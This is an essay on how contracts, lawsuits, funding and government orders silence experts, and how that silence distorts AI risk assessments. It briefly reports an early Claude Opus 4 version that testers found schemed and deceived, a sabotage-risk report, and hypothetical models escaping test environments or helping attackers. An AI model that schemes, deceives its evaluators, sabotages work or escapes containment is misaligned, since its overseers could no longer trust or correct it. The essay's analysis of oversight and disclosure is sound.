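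A person can also go public, but only in certain circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public or when the authorities received a report and took no appropriate action within the legal time limit, which is normally three months and at most six.

The directive would also have weakened the contracts that American companies have used. No agreement can waive the rights it grants, including an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration, which Meta used against Sarah Wynn-Williams. A confidentiality clause does not make people liable for revealing information if they reasonably believed they had to reveal it to expose a breach. This protection does not extend to a former employee who merely thinks a company is reckless, so the contract could still bind them.

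Suppose an engineer at an AI company's Dublin office learns that one of the company's most advanced models helped an outsider attack a hospital, and that managers have decided not to tell the AI Office. The Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents, so the engineer can report the managers' decision and keep the directive's protection. If the engineer instead sends the evidence privately to METR, that protection is much less certain, because METR is neither the employer nor an authority and the message is not public.

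The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whereas California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. An employee in Europe who believes their company's framework is too weak may therefore have a breach to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. The code commits signatories not to punish workers who give authorities information about systemic risks.

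Protection also depends on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but protection against dismissal comes from the national laws of EU countries, and a California court would be unlikely to apply Irish employment law to a job in California. Most people who build the leading American models work in the United States, so the tool may receive its best information from people the directive protects least.

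### The effect of the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to give companies more time to comply. It did not change the whistleblower provision, but it postponed many of the duties whose violation someone might report. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who receives welfare benefits, were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

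| Suspected problem, December 2026 | Can a report rely on the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| A company secretly scores citizens in a way the Act bans | Yes |
| A developer hides a serious incident with one of its most advanced models | Yes |
| A hiring system has not had the testing that the high-risk rules require | Not yet |
| A company lobbies for weaker AI rules | No |

The employee with evidence about the hiring system might still be protected if the system misuses applicants' personal data, because the directive covers breaches of data protection law. But finding out takes legal advice, and an employee who cannot get any may wait to report until the rules apply, by which time the system could have rejected applicants for another year.

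### Lawsuits, grants and national governments

A company can also try to silence critics by suing them, a tactic known as a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP). The company does not need to win, because the legal bills may make the critic give up. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017.

The EU passed a directive against abusive lawsuits that target critics in 2024, and member states had until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early. A judge can require the company that sues to deposit money for the critic's costs, and can penalize it for bringing an abusive case. EU courts must also refuse to enforce judgments from abusive lawsuits brought outside the EU against EU residents.

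The directive might not have saved AlgorithmWatch's project. A case between a Berlin organisation and Facebook's Irish subsidiary would have met the directive's cross-border requirement, but Facebook's privacy argument was probably too serious for a judge to call manifestly unfounded. AlgorithmWatch also gave in when Facebook had only hinted at a lawsuit, so there was no case for a court to dismiss. The directive excludes criminal cases and arbitration, and it covers purely domestic disputes only if the member state chooses to include them.

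None of these laws guarantees critics an income. Many European academics who study AI depend on grants from their government or the EU, and turning down company money can increase that dependence. A researcher who obtains TikTok's internal data still needs someone to pay for the analysis. Article 40 requires the researcher to disclose the funder, but the funder can still choose not to renew the grant.

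A dispute between governments can make this worse, as happened in Hungary. From 2021 Viktor Orbán's government handed most public universities to foundations, many of whose board members were close to the ruling party. In December 2022 the EU's member states barred these foundations and the universities they ran from new EU grants, to protect the money from conflicts of interest. The EU had good reason to distrust the boards, but the measure also hurt academics who opposed them. AI researchers at these universities lost a source of funding that the Hungarian government did not control.

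The rights the EU administers itself are the hardest for a national government to obstruct. The Commission, not the Hungarian government, appointed the Hungarian member of the scientific panel. A researcher in Hungary can apply directly to the Irish regulator for TikTok's data, without asking the Hungarian regulator for an opinion. An engineer can also report directly to the AI Office.

The protections against dismissal and lawsuits depend much more on national laws and courts. Hungary was more than a year late in implementing the Whistleblower Directive, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €1.75 million. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay, so the problem also affects countries with more academic freedom. If a Hungarian company sued a Hungarian engineer over a blog post about its software, the directive on abusive lawsuits would usually not apply, and the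 engineer would have to rely on Hungarian law.

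## How missing criticism changes a risk assessment

If experts keep quiet because of a contract, a visa or a grant, the people assessing a risk may lack facts, overlook mistakes in their own reasoning, and believe that experts agree when they don't.

When outsiders lack a fact, their risk estimates can all be wrong in the same way. Suppose a company's engineers know that a model has escaped from its test environment three times, but outsiders have heard of only one escape. Adding more outside voices would not correct the estimates, because they would all be based on the same wrong number.

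A critic may not need secret information to find a mistake in a risk assessment's reasoning. Suppose a company relies on two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time, and calculates that both will fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. An outside engineer reads the published design and notices that both safeguards depend on the same program for spotting dangerous requests. If the second safeguard fails half the time when the first one does, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is 50 times the company's estimate. One person is enough to correct this error, so losing a single critic may matter a great deal.

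Legislators can rarely check risk calculations themselves, so they tend to look at how many experts seem worried. If the worried experts speak up less than the rest, legislators will underestimate how worried the field is.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 experts have studied a possible harm. Forty put its probability at 10% and sixty put it at 1%, so the mean is

(40 × 10% + 60 × 1%) / 100 = 4.6%

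Now suppose only a quarter of the worried experts speak, compared with nine-tenths of the others. The public hears 10 people say 10% and 54 people say 1%:

(10 × 10% + 54 × 1%) / 64 ≈ 2.4%

The estimate has fallen by almost half, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. The share of experts who seem worried has fallen further, from 40% to 16%.

If the harm would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $460 million according to all 100 experts, but about $241 million according to those who speak. A government that listened only to them would reject a $300 million safeguard that would prevent the harm, even though the full group's estimate would justify buying it.

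An assessor who knows how often each group speaks can undo the damage by dividing the number of speakers in each group by that group's speaking rate. Statisticians use the same method, called inverse probability weighting, to correct surveys that some kinds of people are less likely to answer. Here 10 / 0.25 = 40 and 54 / 0.9 = 60, which restores the original groups and the mean of 4.6%. But if the assessor wrongly believes that half of the worried experts speak, the 10 speakers count as only 20 people:

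(20 × 10% + 60 × 1%) / 80 = 3.25%

This is still too low, though it is closer than making no correction, and in this case it would justify the safeguard.

Silence can also raise an estimate. At an organisation founded to prevent AI catastrophes, the experts who think the danger is small may be the ones who keep quiet to protect their careers. If the speaking rates are reversed, the public hears 36 people say 10% and 15 say 1%, and the mean rises to about 7.4%. A government might then spend $600 million to avoid an expected loss of $460 million.

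| Who speaks, and how the assessor corrects for it | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| 25% of the worried and 90% of the others, no correction | 2.4% |
| The same speakers, corrected with the true rates | 4.6% |
| The same speakers, with the worried group's rate taken as 50% | 3.25% |
| 90% of the worried and 25% of the others, no correction | 7.4% |

In practice nobody knows the speaking rates. An assessor who knows only that 36 of the 100 experts have kept quiet can still calculate limits. The mean is 1.9% if all 36 would say 1%, and 5.1% if all would say 10%. These limits are wide, but reporting them is more honest than reporting only 2.4%. They hold only if the silent experts' estimates fall within the same range as the speakers'. If the 30 worried experts who keep quiet do so because they have seen worse evidence, and would say 20%, the true mean is 7.6%, and an assessor could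 not detect this from either the limits or the weighting.

Even a perfect correction shows only what experts believe, and most of them may be wrong. Sixty of the 100 experts chose 1%, but perhaps only the other forty know about a failed safety test. If the sixty learned of it and moved to 10%, the mean would be 10%, a figure that no reweighting of their earlier opinions could produce. The sixty could also be right, if the forty all relied on one faulty study. Publishing the test result or the study's fault would help in either case.

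Disagreement as wide as in this example is realistic. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security experts by an American think tank, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. Most of the others presumably thought it less likely or had no view. People who are worried do sometimes speak publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about the risks, according to Fortune (2026).

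### Surveys of experts who hold back

Surveys of self-censorship usually ask whether people hold back, but not what they would have said. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024) covers both. Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 professors about ten controversial claims in their field, and for each claim, some were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Those more confident that the claims were true reported censoring themselves more, so someone who heard only the public debate would overestimate how many psychologists rejected the claims. Tenured professors, who are hard to dismiss, reported as much self-censorship as their untenured colleagues, so job security alone may not make people speak, at least when they fear their peers more than their employer.

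In June 2013, the union representing Canadian government scientists invited 15,398 of them to take a survey, which it published as *The Big Chill*. Of the 4,069 who replied, 90% felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work. If their department made a decision that could harm public health, safety or the environment, 86% did not believe they could tell the public about it without censure or retaliation. The union was in dispute with the government and had an interest in such results, and unhappy scientists may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who did not reply felt free to speak to the media, about 24% of those invited did not. By 2017, a new government had relaxed the rules and the union had won scientists a contractual right to speak, but 53% of respondents to a survey that year still felt they could not speak freely to the media.

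Evidence about AI companies is much thinner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies, surveyed such employees anonymously through its network and later opened the survey to the public. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Fifty-five percent of respondents did not know about whistleblowing policies that their companies claimed to have. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. None was confident that a government would understand a report or act on it.

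People in the network of a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues, so these percentages may not describe AI companies as a whole. But they suggest that people also stay silent for reasons other than fear. For example, an engineer who can't tell whether an odd test result matters may say nothing, even at a company that welcomes criticism.

Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, according to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). The question covered safety, capability and accuracy together, so the result doesn't distinguish someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass from someone who hid a failed safety test. This much-repeated figure is too weak to use as a speaking rate in a calculation like the one above.

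AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University for staff of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Respondents don't have to name their employer. AIWI screens out impostors with trivial questions that only insiders could answer. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different data, but a nervous employee could see a contradiction and close the page.

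Another method, the list experiment, would protect respondents even from the people running the survey. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have withheld a safety concern from outsiders". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% of people have withheld a concern, though no individual has admitted it. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way if each half has 500 people and their answers have a standard deviation of 1. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people in the world are close enough to the most advanced models to see the gravest problems, so a survey of 1,000 would need a large share of them.

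### What medicine found about sponsors

Companies and independent groups often test similar medical treatments, so medical researchers can measure how findings differ by funding source. AI researchers so far can't. A 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that combines evidence on medical treatments, covered 75 papers that compared studies funded by drug and device makers with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. If half of the independent studies of a treatment reported that it worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

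The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded studies. The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), based on only six papers. Someone who read only the conclusion of such a study could therefore be misled even if every number in it was correct.

Standard checks of a study's quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the difference. A study can pass all these checks and still compare the sponsor's drug with a weak rival or a low dose of a good one. To notice this, a critic has to ask why the researchers chose that comparison. An AI company could likewise choose a safety test that its model was likely to pass, then run it flawlessly.

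The review has limits even for medicine. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that nineteen of the papers compared the size of the benefits but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine the results. So the review shows how often results favour the sponsor but not how much they exaggerate the benefits.

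The review found no clear difference in how studies reported harms, but its estimate was so imprecise that company-funded studies could have been anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harms. This is the review's least certain result and the most relevant to AI risk assessments, which are mainly about harms. The 27% figure doesn't transfer to AI, where studies of industry ties have mostly counted the ties without comparing research results.

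### India's order on Joshimath

Assessors can also lose public criticism when a government tells its scientists to stop talking. This happened in India in January 2023, in a case unrelated to AI. The Himalayan town of Joshimath was sinking, and cracks had appeared in its buildings. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) published satellite measurements showing that the town had sunk 5.4 cm between 27 December and 8 January.

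On 13 January the National Disaster Management Authority told about a dozen government institutes and their experts not to speak to the media about the sinking or share data on social media. The order was to last until an expert group had delivered its final report, according to The Hindu. ISRO's report disappeared from the agency's website. The state government separately told institutes to get approval before publishing anything on the subject.

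Officials said they wanted to avoid confusion because many institutes were giving their own interpretations (NDTV). A senior scientist said people had "misinterpreted" the satellite report (The Wire). The concern was reasonable, since a town-wide average doesn't show whether a particular house is safe. But the state's chief minister also complained that talk of the town sinking was creating the wrong impression before a winter sports tournament and the pilgrimage season. A joint bulletin from the institutes, with the measurements and an agreed explanation, would have reduced the confusion without hiding the data.

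Eight institutes sent their findings to the disaster authority by the end of January, but the public did not see them. In September the Uttarakhand High Court, which had received the reports in sealed covers, wrote that it saw "no reason" to keep them secret (NDTV). The state then put more than 700 pages online. The institutes broadly agreed that Joshimath stood on loose sediment and that heavy buildings, a growing population and poor drainage had made the subsidence worse, according to The Hindu's *Morainic foundation, population, building pressure behind Joshimath subsidence, say scientific reports* (2023).

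National Herald's *Policymakers play ostrich as Joshimath sinks*, which attacks the government's handling of the crisis, concedes that the reports withheld for those eight months contained no startling new information. A government committee had reached similar conclusions in 1976, as had several later studies (Quartz). But the order deprived the public of up-to-date measurements while people were deciding whether to leave their homes. It also hid how far the institutes agreed, and knowledge of that agreement might have made their advice harder to ignore. Publication alone would not have protected the town, because officials had known of the earlier warnings for decades and still allowed the building to continue.

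### Outside reviews that changed an AI company's assessment

Outside experts changed OpenAI's risk assessment of gpt-oss, a model it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI could not recall the model or stop people from retraining it once it was released, so it first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and tested it. METR and other outsiders reviewed the method. OpenAI reported that it received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent.

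In response to the reviewers' recommendations, OpenAI added training material on fixing failed laboratory procedures, so that the test version came closer to what a determined attacker might build. It ran a new test of that skill with questions the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also spelled out its assumptions about an attacker's money and expertise. The conclusion stayed the same, because the model still fell short of the level OpenAI classifies as high risk. The review therefore gave readers better reason to trust the conclusion, although half the recommendations had no effect.

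In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic trained the model further, reported that the problem was largely gone, and included Apollo's advice in the document published with the release. Without that advice, readers would have seen an assessment of the finished model but not known that testers had concerns about an earlier version.

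In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, along with reviews by METR, an outside organization, and by an internal team. Both teams accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Readers can learn more from published reviews like these than from a statement that experts reviewed the report.

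In all three cases, the company invited the reviewers and chose to publish the results. Outsiders don't know how many other reviews left an assessment unchanged or stayed private.

Uninvited critics have sometimes changed a product. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept it on the market but later updated some safety features, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which studied six publicly named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. This sample probably overstates how often whistleblowers succeed, because those who achieve nothing are less likely to become well known.

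### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also commission assessments that don't belong to any company. The most prominent is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the series. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) let the chair appoint the writers and senior advisers and decide the scope and final wording. A separate panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the drafts.

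The 2026 contributors hold very different views, which helps guard against the one-sided report that so much power in one person's hands could produce. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who argues that AI will change society gradually, like earlier technologies. Two others, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, signed the call to ban superintelligence. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

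Readers can learn about only some of the contributors' conflicts of interest. The 2024 procedures call for openness about contributors' interests, and the 2026 edition prints each contributor's institution. Readers can see, for instance, that one writer works at Apollo Research, which needs companies' permission to test their unreleased models. But an institution's name doesn't reveal a consulting contract, a research grant or shares in an AI company. Members of the EU's scientific panel publish declarations of interest, and the report's contributors could do the same.

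OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft. They know things about their models that the writers don't, so leaving them out could lead to errors, but they also have a reason to soften passages about themselves. The writers decide which comments to accept. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Doing the same for AI would show readers what changes each company requested.

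The International AI Safety Report's procedures deal with disagreement more directly than the EU's ethics group did in 2019. If members of the government-nominated panel still object to a near-final draft, they may have their views printed in a footnote or appendix. The rules date from the first report, but the UK government still listed them for the series in July 2025. Writers and outside reviewers have no such right if the chair rejects their objections, and panel members may be reluctant to contradict the government that nominated them. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

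The report also states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor. It is therefore wrong to claim that more than 100 experts agree with every sentence, but a busy minister may still get that impression from the long list of names. Printing the range of contributors' estimates beside each major risk would prevent this. The 2026 edition moves towards this by using forecasts and scenarios from outside research groups.

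An assessment can also miss criticism because of what it covers. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the International AI Safety Report project had a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders. The 2026 edition is narrower than the previous one because it concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues explain that other assessments, such as the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, consider broader concerns. The choice is defensible, but someone who reads only the 2026 edition won't learn what experts on the omitted subjects think.

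### Whether confidential channels are enough

If experts could report every problem privately, public criticism of companies and governments might be unnecessary. Confidential channels protect trade secrets and frightened employees, and they let a company fix a problem before outsiders can exploit it. Since April 2024, OpenAI has run a 24-hour line where employees can raise concerns anonymously.

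A private report can supply a missing fact if the recipient understands it and is willing to act. Nathan Labenz, the host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He says he took these concerns to OpenAI's board and that the company then dismissed him from the programme. This is his own account, but it shows how a private channel can fail without anyone outside noticing. Many respondents to AIWI's survey trusted neither their company nor the government to respond, and employees who feel that way have little reason to report a concern privately.

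Errors in reasoning are harder to fix in private because fewer people look for them. In the example of the two safeguards, the outside engineer found the shared weakness by reading a public document. A regulator with the same document might have found it too, but only if someone on its staff knew to look for it.

Private reports do not correct a false appearance of agreement. If all 36 silent experts in the worked example wrote to a regulator, the regulator could calculate the correct 4.6%, but legislators and the public would still hear 2.4%. Similarly, in Joshimath, the disaster authority had the institutes' findings in January, but the people living in the cracked houses did not.

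Companies could reduce this problem without revealing what anyone reported. Koch suggests that they publish how many concerns they received, how many remain open and how many people complained of retaliation. These figures would give outsiders some idea of how much criticism they aren't hearing. But one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after it campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

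### Disclosures that create danger

Some criticism would do harm if the critic published all of it. A researcher who proves that a model helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus could give readers the same help by publishing the conversation. In most cases, though, the critic can publish the finding without the instructions.

| What the critic knows | Who needs the details at once | What the public can learn |
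|---|---|---|
| Wording that makes a model give dangerous biological advice | The company and the regulator | That the safeguard failed, and how often |
| A security flaw that attackers could use | The company | The full details, once engineers have fixed it or a deadline has passed |
| A calculation error in a published safety report | Everyone | Everything |
| That many of a company's safety staff oppose a release | The company's board and the regulator | The number of people and their main reasons |

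Computer security researchers have long worked the way the second row describes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Without a deadline, a company that could postpone publication indefinitely would have less reason to hurry. A deadline works less well for a model like gpt-oss, because a company can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

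In 2011, two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. Scientists, officials and journalists could still argue about whether anyone should do such experiments, because they knew what the teams had achieved. After the teams revised their papers, the board supported full publication in March 2012, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The public could see from the split vote that a third of the board still had doubts about the second paper.

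Sometimes the finding itself is dangerous. Attackers who read that a particular chatbot will help with biological weapons learn where to look, even without the exact wording of the prompt. It is reasonable to delay publication while the company repairs the model or takes it offline. But a company that decides alone what is too dangerous to publish can call any embarrassing finding dangerous. A regulator or independent evaluator who has seen the evidence could decide how long the delay should last, and could announce immediately that a serious finding exists.
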